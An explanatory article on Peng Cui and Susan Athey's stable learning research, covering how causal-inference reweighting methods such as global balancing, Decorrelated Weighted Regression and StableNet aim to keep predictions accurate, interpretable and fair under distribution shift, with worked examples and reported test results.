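# Peng Cui and Susan Athey on stable learning: using causal inference to make predictions hold up on new data

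## What Cui and Athey argue, and how they came to it

Stable learning is a line of machine learning research that uses methods from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to build predictive models that stay accurate on data unlike the data they learned from. The computer scientist Peng Cui, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the economist Susan Athey, of Stanford University, made the case for it in *Stable learning establishes some common ground between causal inference and machine learning*, a 2022 Perspective in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. They argue in their abstract that ideas from causality can improve prediction itself, "if predictive stability, explainability and fairness are important". Researchers usually present causal inference as an addition to machine learning, in which a predictive model estimates an unknown outcome and causal methods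 then help with interventions and decisions, which require knowing what an action would change.

Cui and Athey do not claim that causal ideas make every model more accurate, and some users of prediction have little need of them. In *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, Athey (2019) had already described which users might need them and which might not. A technology firm that re-estimates its models on fresh data every day may hardly notice when a pattern in the data breaks down. But lenders may hold a credit-scoring model fixed, because changing it makes it hard to assess the risk of the customers who accept an offer, and a medical scoring model might stay the same for many years. The account below takes the Perspective's position from its abstract alone, and the detail from other works by Cui, Athey and their co-authors.

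### Learning from examples

Most predictive models come from supervised learning. An analyst collects examples that record features (such as a patient's age, income and test results) and an outcome (whether the patient survived), and an algorithm searches for a rule that links the two. Mathematically, the algorithm estimates E[Y | X = x], the average outcome Y among cases whose features X take the values x. The analyst then checks the rule on a test set of examples the algorithm did not use. According to Athey, the only two substantive assumptions most such methods need are that the observations are independent of one another and that features and outcome have the same joint distribution (how often each combination of their values occurs) in the training set and the test set.

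In practice the distributions often differ, which researchers call a distribution shift. Cui and Athey's first paper together, *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), uses the word "environment" for a setting that data come from, such as a hospital or a state, and defines it by its joint distribution of features and outcome. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (2020), the same five authors point out that regions, schools and hospitals may serve different populations, and that the correlations among people's characteristics may differ as well. For example, an ethnic group may be more disadvantaged in one region than in another, so that ethnicity carries different information about income in each.

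In slides from 2018, the authors illustrate the danger with cancer survival. Patients' income predicts survival much better in a city hospital than in a university hospital. A model trained on the city hospital's records would give weight to income and so misjudge patients at the university hospital. If higher income went with better survival in the city, the model would underestimate survival for the university hospital's poorer patients and overestimate it for the richer ones. The city hospital's own data would not reveal the fault, because a test set from the same hospital contains the same correlation.

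A misleading pattern of this kind is usually called a spurious correlation: a correlation that does not come from an effect on the outcome and may vanish or reverse elsewhere. Athey gives a clearer example, in which more videos show cats with pianos than dogs with pianos for some years. A piano then helps predict that the animal is a cat, until videos of piano-playing dogs become popular. She explains that algorithms pick up such patterns because they search exhaustively through a very large number of possible models for the one that predicts best. The hospital example is less clear-cut because income may have a real effect on survival where patients pay for better treatment themselves. In that case, a causal relation differs between the two hospitals, which complicates the argument, as explained below.

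### What causal inference estimates

Causal inference means estimating how an outcome would change if someone changed one of the variables. Athey uses a data set of hotel prices and occupancy rates to explain how this differs from prediction. Hotels raise prices as they fill up, so a chain can use its competitors' posted prices to guess how full they are. But it can't use the same correlation to work out what a 5 percent price rise would do to its own occupancy, because the correlation doesn't show that higher prices attract guests. Demand is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (price) and the outcome (occupancy).

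To separate the effect of price from the effect of demand, the analyst needs an experiment or some variation in price unrelated to demand, such as a change in the hotel's costs. A model that captures the true causal effect (raising the price lowers occupancy) will fit a test set worse than an ordinary predictive model, as long as prices and occupancy still move together there as they did in the training data. It does better when the firm changes its prices. Athey describes economists as giving up predictive accuracy in the current environment to learn about a more fundamental relationship. Stable learning extends this reasoning from deliberate changes to changes that nobody chose, such as a move from one hospital to another.

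Many causal studies have no experiment to draw on, so they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. If doctors gave a drug mostly to younger patients, the treated group would do better even if the drug were useless. One remedy, called balancing, is to give some patients more weight than others so that the treated and untreated groups look alike in age and every other recorded respect. The analyst can then attribute the remaining difference in outcomes to the drug, provided that the records include all the confounders. Kuang and colleagues observe in the 2018 paper that these methods require the analyst to know beforehand which variable is the treatment. A prediction problem may involve hundreds of features, with no indication of which ones have an effect.

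### The argument in steps

The steps below are a reconstruction from the abstract, Athey's chapter and the two earlier joint papers. Cui and Athey might divide the argument differently.

1. A learning algorithm makes use of any correlation that lowers its error on the training data, whatever lies behind that correlation. (See the section on stability.)
2. Some of these correlations change from one environment to another. (See the sections on stability and on whether causal features predict better on new data.)
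3. Relations between causes and their effects change less. (See the section on whether causal features predict better, which covers a test on 16 tasks.)
4. A model that rests on causal relations will therefore have a steadier error across environments. (See the same section for real data, and the section on stability for the method.)
5. Such a model is also easier to explain, because the weight on each feature reflects that feature's own effect, and fairer, because traits that merely accompany the outcome receive no weight. (See the section on explainability and fairness.)

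Most of the burden falls on the claim that causal relations change less, and the two joint papers assume it rather than show it. They divide the features into stable features, S, and unstable features, V. In the 2020 version Kuang and colleagues assume that in every environment

E(Y | S = s, V = v) = E(Y | S = s) = f(s).

The first equality means that the unstable features add nothing to the expected outcome once the stable features are known. If an animal's ears and whiskers are visible, for example, a piano in the picture gives no further help in identifying it. The second equality uses a single function f for all environments, which means that the relation between the stable features and the outcome never changes. This is a much stronger assumption than that it "changes less". Cui and Athey also assume that the data include every stable feature. This assumption fails if income affects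 survival in one hospital but not in the other, and no recorded feature accounts for the difference.

The word "causal" poses a further difficulty. In the 2018 paper, Kuang and colleagues apply it to every feature on which the expected outcome really depends, and concede that "structural" might describe the relationship better in some applications. Their example is a cat's ears, nose and whiskers, which are stable signs of a cat in any photograph but do not cause the animal to be a cat. The wider usage lets the argument cover image recognition, where few features are causes of anything. It also makes "causal" almost a synonym for "stable", so the claim that causal relations are stable becomes nearly true by definition. It would still need to be shown that an analyst can find such features in data from a single environment, without knowing in advance which they are.

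A model's error can also be stable without being small, since a model that predicts equally badly everywhere is perfectly stable. In the 2020 paper, Kuang and colleagues accept that their method might do worse than standard ones on test data that resemble the training data, and they expect it to do better on data that do not. Whether that gain is worth having depends on how large the shifts are in practice, which can't be determined from theory alone.

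In her chapter, Athey had already connected causal models with explanation. She argued that they are typically easy to interpret because each number in them measures something well defined, such as the average effect of a treatment on a given population. She also warned against the common view that a simple model is an understandable one. Parents' education, parents' income and a child's education tend to rise together, so if a model leaves out income, the coefficient on parents' education absorbs part of income's role and readers will misinterpret it. Her discussion of fairness did not involve causality. She expected algorithms to make the allocation of resources fairer on the whole, since they can use more information than people and so rely less on stereotypes, and she proposed constraining the algorithm to deal with bad distributional consequences. The 2022 abstract goes further than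 this by giving fairness, along with stability and explainability, as a reason to bring causality into learning.

### How the collaboration came about

Cui, a computer scientist, and Athey, an economist, had both published work on balancing before they worked together, so their contributions don't divide neatly into machine learning from Cui and causal inference from Athey.

Athey holds a chair in the economics of technology at Stanford's business school, whose page *Susan Athey* lists the intersection of causal inference and artificial intelligence as part of her current research. In 2016 she, Guido Imbens and Stefan Wager developed a method that Athey calls residual balancing, which estimates the effect of a treatment when there are very many possible confounders. Older methods model each person's probability of receiving the treatment and derive weights from it. Residual balancing chooses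 the weights directly, by numerical optimisation, so that the treated and untreated groups match, and combines them with a regression model of the outcome. It needs no model of how people came to receive the treatment, but it assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the features and that only a few of them matter. One intended use was at technology firms, because their systems assign advertisements and recommendations by complicated rules.

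Cui received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2010. Future Forum's short biography, *Peng CUI*, lists "causally-regularized machine learning" among his interests, along with networks and social dynamics. In 2017 he published two papers on estimating treatment effects with his doctoral student Kun Kuang, the Tsinghua researcher Bo Li and others. In one, they proposed a balancing method that simultaneously learns how much each confounder matters and how to weight the examples. That year he also released a preprint with Kuang, Li and Zheyan Shen on correlation and causality in image classification. A 2018 paper by the same four and Peixuan Chen dealt with learning from data whose selection bias is unknown, a problem close to stable prediction.

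Kuang is the documented link between the two groups. His academic home page, *Kun KUANG*, lists Cui as a co-adviser of his doctorate and records a stay with Athey's group at Stanford from September 2017 to September 2018. Athey's chapter originated at a conference in September 2017. The first joint paper followed in June 2018, during Kuang's visit. Its other authors were Li and Ruoxuan Xiong, who was then at Stanford and shared equal credit with Kuang.

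The five authors took on a harder problem than most earlier work on distribution shift, because they assumed a single training environment and no knowledge of where the model would be used next. One established approach reweights the training data to resemble the test data, so it needs to know about the test data. Another looks for relations that hold across several training sets, so it depends on how varied those sets are. Kuang and colleagues instead extended balancing from one treatment to every feature in turn, after compressing the features with a neural network.

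In 2019 Cui and the machine learning researcher Tong Zhang presented a tutorial, *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The abstract presents causal inference as a tool for "explanatory and stable learning", with methods meant to improve both interpretability and stability, two of the three aims of the Perspective. It doesn't include the third, fairness, but Cui, Kuang, Li and others published a paper on fairness in algorithmic decisions the following year.

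The second joint paper, from 2020, had the same five authors and addressed two limits of the first. By their own account, the earlier method worked only with features and outcomes that take two values, such as yes and no, and it did not account for model misspecification. A model is misspecified when its form cannot express the true relation, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Kuang and colleagues dealt with both limits by using weights that make the features uncorrelated. Cui and Athey wrote the 2022 Perspective by themselves.

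dblp's *Susan Athey*, a page in a computer science bibliography that runs to April 2025, lists these three works with Cui and no others. dblp's *Peng Cui 0001*, which runs to late 2025, lists the same three. Most of the later work on stable learning has come from Cui's side. Kuang, Xiong, Li and Cui continued with a further method for stable prediction, without Athey, and Cui's group carried the approach into survival analysis in 2024, again in Nature Machine Intelligence. Athey's own later publications with other co-authors include a model that predicts workers' careers from large collections of job histories.

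## Stability: how balancing the training data is meant to secure it

In the 2018 paper, Kuang and colleagues turned stable prediction from a single training environment into a task with a definite score. Two numbers measure how well a model does. If |E| is the number of environments and Error(e) is the model's error in environment e, then

Average error = (1/|E|) × Σ Error(e)

Stability error = √[ Σ (Error(e) − Average error)² / (|E| − 1) ]

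where both sums run over all the environments. The stability error is the standard deviation of the model's error. Because a uniformly bad model would score zero on it, the task asks for both numbers to be small.

The authors tuned their models to minimise the average error plus five times the stability error, which strongly favours steadiness. Suppose one model has errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three environments, while another has an error of 0.3 in all three. The first model is better in two environments and equal in the third, but it scores 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 against 0.3 for the second, so the rule selects the second. An unusually good result raises the stability error just as much as an unusually bad one.

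### What the method assumes

The key assumption about the stable features S and the unstable features V is the one given earlier, written with probabilities instead of expectations. In every environment,

P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S),

and P(Y | S) is the same function everywhere. Kuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction*, a later paper with the same first author, drew out a consequence: environments can then differ only in how the features are distributed. Whether real data behave this way is a matter for the section on causal features.

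Kuang and colleagues also rule out unobserved confounders, such as smoking if the hospital records left it out.

The remaining assumption is overlap. For each feature X_j, whatever values the other features take,

0 < P(X_j = 1 | all other features) < 1.

The authors prove that, for features with two values, this gives every combination of values a positive probability. If every photograph that showed a dog's ears also showed grass, no weights could separate the effects of the two features.

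### From one treatment to every feature

For a single treatment, such as the drug in the earlier example, balancing means choosing the patients' weights so as to minimise

‖ weighted mean of X among the treated − weighted mean of X among the untreated ‖²

where X contains the patients' other features.

In a prediction problem any feature might be the "treatment". Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, had already dealt with this difficulty. Balancing each feature separately requires a new set of weights every time, which for 80 features and 4,000 examples means 320,000 weights. They considered this infeasible with many features, and looked instead for one set of weights that balances the data whichever feature plays the part of the treatment. The 2018 paper adopts the same device, global balancing, and chooses the weights W to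 minimise

Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} [ P_W(X_k = 1 | X_j = 1) − P_W(X_k = 1 | X_j = 0) ]²

where P_W is a proportion in the weighted data. Each bracket compares how often feature k occurs among examples that have feature j and among examples that lack it. When all the brackets are zero, no two features are correlated.

The algorithm then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the weighted examples. It alternates between updating the weights and updating the regression coefficients until the combined objective stops improving. A penalty on the squared weights keeps a few examples from dominating.

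Kuang and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if overlap holds and the data are plentiful. One solution gives each example the weight 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability of its combination of features. In a large sample, a proportion P(x) of the examples has that combination, so its total weight is proportional to P(x) × 1/P(x) = 1, the same for every combination. Each feature is then present in half of the weighted data whatever the values of the others, so the features are independent. V was related to Y only through its association with S, so removing that association makes V independent of Y as well. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) shows more generally that, under ideal assumptions, any weights that make the features independent allow a regression to screen out features outside the smallest stable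 set.

### A worked example

In an example with 100 people, each person has a stable feature S, an unstable feature V and an outcome Y. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 if S = 1 and 0.2 if S = 0, whatever the value of V.

| S | V | People | Expected number with Y = 1 | Weight 1/P(x) | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 32 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
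| 0 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 2.5 | 100 |

Before reweighting, Y = 1 for 34 of the 50 people with V = 1 (68 percent) and for 16 of the 50 with V = 0 (32 percent). V appears useful for predicting Y only because most people with V = 1 also have S = 1. In an environment where S and V usually differed, the two percentages would swap, and a model that relied on V would be wrong more often than right.

After reweighting, half of the people with V = 1 have S = 1, and so do half of those with V = 0. The rate of Y = 1 is then 50 percent in both groups. The effect of S is unchanged, with a rate of Y = 1 of 80 percent among people with S = 1 and 20 percent among those with S = 0.

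### Where ordinary regression is enough

An ordinary regression that included both S and V would reach the same answer without weights, because V makes no difference among people with the same S. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that simple methods such as ordinary least squares can estimate the stable relation when there are only a few discrete features and the data set is large enough. A regularised regression, which penalises large coefficients, can also do so when there are many features but only a few matter.

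The difficulty they have in mind arises when many features matter and examples are scarce. The lasso, a common regularised regression, then leaves out many features that do affect the outcome. The features it retains absorb part of the effect of the missing ones, as parents' education did in Athey's example, and the predictions go wrong when the correlations between the two change. (Ordinary regression also runs into trouble when the model is misspecified, which the next section takes up.)

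For data with many features, the paper's full method, Deep Global Balancing Regression, adds an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses each example's features into a shorter list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the originals. For each feature in turn, the weights then need to balance only a compressed version of the others. The logistic regression also uses compressed features, which can represent combinations of the original features that a plain logistic regression would miss. The authors expect compression to make overlap easier to satisfy and extreme weights rarer. In support, they cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that there are mappings into far fewer dimensions that nearly preserve the distances between points. But training an auto-encoder might not find such a mapping, and preserving distances does not ensure overlap.

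Kuang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error when balance is imperfect, for a version of the method that holds the weights fixed. The fitted model's expected error exceeds that of the best model of its type by no more than the sum of three terms. The first grows with the model's complexity, the second reflects chance variation in the sample, and both shrink as the number of examples grows. The third is proportional to the remaining imbalance, which is how far the weighted features are from independence. However, the bound applies to error on data whose features are independent. In a new hospital or state the features will usually be correlated, so the bound is informative there only if the model has recovered P(Y | S).

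### Tests on simulated data

The authors simulated data sets with 20, 40 or 80 features and 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 training examples. Two-fifths of the features were stable, and the outcome depended on some of these individually and on others in pairs. In some versions the stable and unstable features started out independent, and in others one group influenced the other.

To create different environments, they kept an example with probability r if its unstable features matched the outcome and with probability 1 − r otherwise. They trained the models at values of r from 0.65 to 0.85, where the unstable features are good predictors, and tested them over a range of values.

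This selection deliberately breaks the key assumption. Among people whose stable features S leave the outcome Y at fifty-fifty, selection on a single unstable feature V at r = 0.85 makes V match Y for 85 percent of them, so V carries information about Y that S does not. The simulations tested whether the method would help even where the theory offers no guarantee, and it did. Global balancing made logistic regression steadier across environments, and the full method was steadier and more accurate still. Its advantage was greatest when there were few examples relative to the number of features. A second set of simulations tied the selection to the stable features instead of the outcome, which leaves the assumption intact, and the methods ranked in the same order.

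In a further test with 2,000 examples and 20 features, both the average error and the stability error fell at first as the emphasis on balance increased. After a certain point, the stability error kept falling while the average error slowly rose.

Choosing that emphasis is awkward because tuning requires several environments and the analyst has only one. The authors created more by resampling the training data to vary the distribution of the unstable features. They used the method itself to decide which features were unstable, so a mistake there would carry over into the tuning.

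### The WeChat advertisement

The real data came from an advertisement for Longchamp handbags on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, in September 2015. The advertisement drew 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes. The features included users' age, gender, number of friends, type of phone and account settings. To improve overlap, the researchers converted each feature to a binary one and dropped any that fewer than 20 percent or more than 80 percent of users had. When they created environments by biased selection, as in the simulations, the results were much the same.

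They also trained the models on users aged 20 to 29 and tested them on that group and on users aged 30 to 39, 40 to 49, and 50 or over. This is closer to a shift that an advertiser might face. The method did about as well as the baselines in the youngest group and better in the three older ones, but its stability error was worse. They attributed this to the share of likes, which varied with age. After they resampled the data so that every group had the overall share, about 14 percent, the method beat the baselines on both measures.

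The correction resamples by outcome, which multiplies the odds of a like by the same factor for everyone in a group, but by different factors for groups that started with different shares of likes. So if users with the same features were equally likely to click "like" at every age before the resampling, they were not afterwards. The key assumption can therefore hold in at most one of the two comparisons. An advertiser also could not make this correction in advance, because it requires knowing how future users will respond.

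All the baselines, in both the simulations and the WeChat tests, were forms of logistic regression: the plain model, one with an auto-encoder, and one with global balancing but no auto-encoder. Kuang and colleagues reasoned that their method builds on logistic regression and that analysts could balance other models in the same way. The comparison isolates what balancing adds, but it doesn't show whether the method would outperform a different kind of model or the methods that look for stable relations across several training sets.

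The WeChat data may also have been an easy case for overlap. Kuang, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar filter to the same data and were left with ten binary features, which have only 1,024 possible combinations across 107,999 users. This is close to the situation in which the authors themselves say ordinary regression should be adequate.

### Overlap with many features

The simulations were much harder in this respect. Even 20 features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the largest training set had 4,000 examples, so more than 99 percent of the combinations never appeared. Weighting can't make up for a combination with no examples. Kuang and colleagues measure the resulting imbalance by the largest bracket left in the balancing formula, which lies between 0 and 1. By their worst-case calculation, it reaches 1 once half of the combinations are missing, and all of their simulations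 were missing far more than half.

In the worst case, the missing combinations are the most damaging ones, but the weights may do much better in practice. Twenty features form only 190 pairs, so an algorithm that can adjust 4,000 weights has plenty of freedom to balance the features pair by pair. This may explain why the method performed well in simulations that its theorems do not cover.

But pairwise balance is weaker than the independence that the theorems require. For example, V can be uncorrelated with each of two stable features separately, yet usually be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. If the outcome depends on whether they agree, a model without a term for their combination will give weight to V. Similarly, in a simulation by Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, global balancing removed the correlation between an unstable feature and the stable ones, but the unstable feature remained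 correlated with the product of two stable features, and so with the outcome. Their alternative selects a small subset of examples whose features combine as evenly as in a designed experiment. On the WeChat age groups, it predicted better than the version of global balancing without the auto-encoder. The 2018 paper had mentioned another remedy, including products of features in the balancing formula, but this adds many more conditions for the weights to meet.

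Statisticians have reached similar conclusions about overlap in studies of a single treatment. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) examined strict overlap, which keeps everyone's probability of treatment away from 0 and 1. They proved that it limits how much the treated and untreated can differ on average, and that the limit tightens as features are added unless the features are highly correlated. So with many features that aren't highly correlated, strict overlap requires the data to be nearly balanced already. For example, suppose half the people receive the treatment, everyone's probability of receiving it is between 10 and 90 percent, and the features are binary and uncorrelated within each group. Their formula then caps the average difference in how common a feature is at about 15 percentage points for 80 features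 and 4 points for 1,000.

Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is a strong assumption and that exact weights are unavailable when there are many features. They reply that approximate balance still reduces the correlations, and that the auto-encoder helps by lowering the number of dimensions. *Approximate Residual Balancing* (2016), by Athey, Imbens and Wager, gives the first point some support by showing that approximate balance can be good enough even with more features than examples. But that result covers only one treatment and still assumes overlap in the population. The problem remains open even for single treatments. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes weights that tolerate some lack of overlap, but calls for further methods where features far outnumber examples.

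Even when the weights balance the features, unequal weights waste data. By a standard measure of effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², the 100 people in the worked example count as only 64. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Cui co-wrote, shows how much this can matter. It tests the weighting method from Cui and Athey's 2020 paper on simulated data with strongly correlated stable features. With 1,000 examples, the method's average error was 0.600, against 0.393 for ordinary least squares, and it was hardly any steadier (stability errors of 0.054 and 0.057). With 15,000 examples, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.391 and 0.382, and the weighted model was somewhat steadier.

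The weights did better in another simulation with 1,000 examples, in which the unstable features were also strongly correlated with one another. They cut the stability error from 0.158 to 0.055 without increasing the average error. Yu and colleagues propose computing the weights from ten different random starting points and averaging the results. In the first simulation, this reduced the average error at 1,000 examples from 0.600 to 0.507, still well above the error of ordinary least squares.

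## Explainability and fairness: what it takes to isolate each feature's effect

A regression coefficient explains a prediction only if it reflects its feature's own effect. In Athey's example, the coefficient on parents' education was misleading because the model left out income. A coefficient can also mislead when the model includes every relevant variable but has the wrong shape. Suppose patients' risk of death hardly changes with age until 65 and then climbs steeply, but an analyst fits a straight line. If the data include which patients have retired, the coefficient on retirement will absorb some of the steeper rise after 65. A reader might conclude that retiring is dangerous, and the model would mispredict in a region where most people retire at 55.

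### How a misspecified model goes wrong

In the 2020 paper, Kuang and colleagues split the stable relation, f(S), into a straight-line part and a remainder, g(S), which contains any curves and interactions:

Y = β_S S + g(S) + β_V V + ε, with β_V = 0.

The analyst leaves out g(S) and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. With one stable and one unstable feature, both measured from their averages, the estimated coefficient on V is, apart from random noise,

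β̂_V = β_V + mean(V × g(S)) / mean(V²) + [mean(V × S) / mean(V²)] × (β_S − β̂_S).

Since β_V is zero, every term after it is bias. The term with g(S) measures how closely V tracks the omitted curve, as retirement tracks the bend at 65. The remaining term adds any error in the coefficient of S, in proportion to the correlation between V and S. In the matching equation for S, error in the coefficient of V adds bias in the same way. More data will not remove the bias, which depends on correlations in the training environment and not on the number of examples.

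### Decorrelated Weighted Regression

The paper's remedy, Decorrelated Weighted Regression, again reweights the training examples. Unlike global balancing, it handles any numerical feature, because it penalises covariances. It looks for weights W that make the following sum small:

Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} [ mean_W(X_j X_k) − mean_W(X_j) × mean_W(X_k) ]²

where mean_W is an average over the weighted data. Each bracket is the weighted covariance of two features, which is zero when they have no straight-line relation.

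Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of features, there are weights that bring this sum to zero as the number of examples grows. One solution weights each example by how common its combination of feature values would be if the features were independent, divided by how common the combination actually is. Many other weights also work, so the method limits the average of W², which keeps the weights from varying too much and, under further conditions, leaves a single solution.

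As in global balancing, the algorithm adjusts the weights and the coefficients in turn, starting with equal weights and zero coefficients. It minimises the weighted squared error, Σ W_i (Y_i − X_i β)², within limits on the covariances, the variance of the weights and the size of the coefficients.

If the weights made all the features independent, both bias terms would vanish. The covariance penalty only removes the correlation between V and S, but one of the bias terms depends on the correlation between V and g(S), which the penalty does not target. The authors report that this correlation also fell in their experiments.

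### What the tests found

In the simulations, the outcome was a linear function of the stable features plus a nonlinear term, such as the product of three of them, which the fitted models omitted. The authors created environments by selecting examples in which some unstable features were correlated with f(S), the stable part of the outcome. A number r set the strength and direction of this correlation. The selection used f(S) rather than the outcome itself, so the key assumption held, which it did not in the main 2018 simulations.

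With 2,000 examples, 10 features and r = 1.7 in training, the method did better than ordinary least squares. Its total error in the coefficients of the unstable features was 0.077, compared with 0.332 for ordinary least squares. Its average error over the test environments was 0.473, compared with 0.514, and its stability error was 0.012, compared with 0.090. The lasso and two other regularised regressions did slightly worse than ordinary least squares. With 4,000 examples, the coefficient error of ordinary least squares was still 0.338, which is consistent with the bias formula.

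The weighted model's advantage came from environments where the correlation reversed. Where the correlation was similar to that in the training data, the model predicted worse than the baselines, because V was a useful stand-in for the omitted term.

The coefficients of the stable features, which matter just as much for explanation, improved less. Their true sizes add up to 3, and the total error in them fell from 0.887 to 0.581. The gains also shrank with more features, as the results for 2,000 examples and r = 1.5 show:

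| Features | Coefficient error on V, least squares | Coefficient error on V, weighted | Stability error, least squares | Stability error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.426 | 0.260 | 0.116 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.138 | 0.073 |

With 40 features, the method still cut the stability error by nearly half, but its coefficients on the unstable features were only 8 percent more accurate. So predictions can become much more stable while the coefficients remain poor explanations of each feature's effect.

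The models were also tested on real data from the US Environmental Protection Agency, where they predicted PM10, a measure of particles in the air, from temperature, humidity, pressure, and wind speed and direction. The authors treated ten states as separate environments, training the models on one, tuning them on four and testing them on all ten. The method did worse than the baselines in states whose weather resembled the training state's, and better in states whose weather differed more. Its error varied least across the states.

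This fits the paper's prediction, but the test was not fully independent, because four of the ten test states had already been used to tune the models. The problem also allows only one training environment, so tuning on several states gives the analyst extra information. The assumption that the data include every stable feature is also doubtful here, because traffic, industry and dust affect PM10 but were not among the features.

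### Uncorrelated features can still mislead

A small counterexample, which is not from the paper, shows what the covariance penalty can miss. S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome Y equals S². V is an unstable feature that matches S² in 80 percent of cases. In 150 examples, the counts are:

| S | Y | Examples with V = 1 | Examples with V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
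| 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 10 |

The average of S is zero whether V is 1 or 0, so S and V are uncorrelated. Equal weights make the covariance penalty zero and have the smallest possible variance, so there is no reason to change them. But Y = 1 in 80 of the 90 examples with V = 1 and in 20 of the 60 with V = 0. A linear model therefore gives V a coefficient of 0.89 − 0.33 = 0.56, when it should be zero, and gives S a coefficient of zero.

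The joint fit could even worsen the problem by raising V's coefficient. It can lower the weighted error by giving less weight to examples that the line fits badly, which here are the ones where V and S² disagree. If V matched S² in only 20 percent of cases in a new environment, the mean squared error of the equally weighted model would rise from 0.15 to 0.46. A model that always predicted the average outcome would have an error of 0.22 in both environments.

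Kuang and colleagues propose fixing this by including higher moments in the penalty, so that the weights must also remove correlations between powers of the features. In the counterexample, it is enough to add the condition that S² and V be uncorrelated, but an analyst who suspects that S² matters could add it to the regression instead. Analysts generally do not know which conditions matter. Ten features form 45 pairs, and covering every combination of powers up to the third would take 405 conditions. Even these would not directly cover a product of three features, such as the omitted term in the paper's own simulations.

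Cui's group has tested another way to reach full independence. The method shuffles each feature separately to create artificial data with independent features, then derives the weights from a classifier trained to tell the real data from the shuffled data. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* compared this method with Decorrelated Weighted Regression on data with ten features, five of them stable. When a small neural network generated part of the outcome and the spurious correlation was strong, Decorrelated Weighted Regression failed to pick out the stable features, while the shuffling method did much better. Decorrelated Weighted Regression coped well when the omitted term was a product of three features.

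Even with full independence, the linear model in the counterexample would not be a good explanation. V's coefficient would be zero, but so would S's, because Y is equally high on both sides of S = 0. The model would predict 2/3 for everyone, and its coefficients would suggest that S has no effect, although S completely determines the outcome. According to the theoretical analysis, the weights can miss a stable feature in this way, but such cases are very rare. Perfect symmetry is unusual, but partial symmetry is more common and would leave S with a coefficient that understates its importance.

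### From coefficients to deep networks

An accurate coefficient is one kind of explanation, and it requires features that people can name. The internal features that deep neural networks compute from raw data such as pixels often have no obvious meaning. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extends reweighting to these networks with a method called StableNet. It passes each internal feature through several randomly chosen cosine functions and selects weights that remove the correlations between the results. Because cosines are curved, this can detect relations that an ordinary covariance misses, including the one between S² and V.

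The authors trained networks on images in which most of the dogs were in water. They drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. The standard network's maps highlighted both the dog and the water, while StableNet's highlighted mostly the dog. This is useful evidence that StableNet relies less on the background. But the maps don't show what the network computes from the highlighted pixels, and making the internal features independent doesn't make them interpretable. For deep networks, then, stability is a stronger argument for stable learning than explainability.

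### The case for fairness

The strongest argument that stable learning improves fairness rests on the regional differences in ethnic disadvantage mentioned earlier. A model that uses ethnicity as a stand-in for income will apply the pattern it learned in one region to another, where it may misjudge members of particular ethnic groups. A model that relied only on stable features would avoid this error.

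There is evidence of this problem in medical imaging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from other hospitals. They measured how much information about age, race and sex each model's internal features contained. Models with more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. For age, the correlation was 0.82 when the task was to identify healthy patients.

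Fairness at one hospital often failed to carry over to others. A model trained on Stanford data wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston data, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and trait, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a model without seeing the new hospitals' data. Choosing the model with the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at those hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This supports the idea that removing unstable information helps fairness transfer. It supports stable learning only indirectly, because the most successful training method, unlike Cui and Athey's, targeted traits the researchers had named in advance.

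### Which kind of fairness

A gap in missed illness is one of several measures of fairness. In the definitions below, A is a protected trait, such as sex, and Ŷ is the model's yes-or-no prediction.

- Demographic parity requires the model to say yes equally often in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).
- Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

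A perfectly stable model can fail both. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of the outcome is 80 percent if S = 1 and 20 percent if S = 0, regardless of sex. Half of the men and a fifth of the women have S = 1. A model that predicts the outcome whenever S = 1 gives no weight to sex, yet it predicts the outcome for 50 percent of men and 20 percent of women. Among people who have the outcome, it identifies 80 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women.

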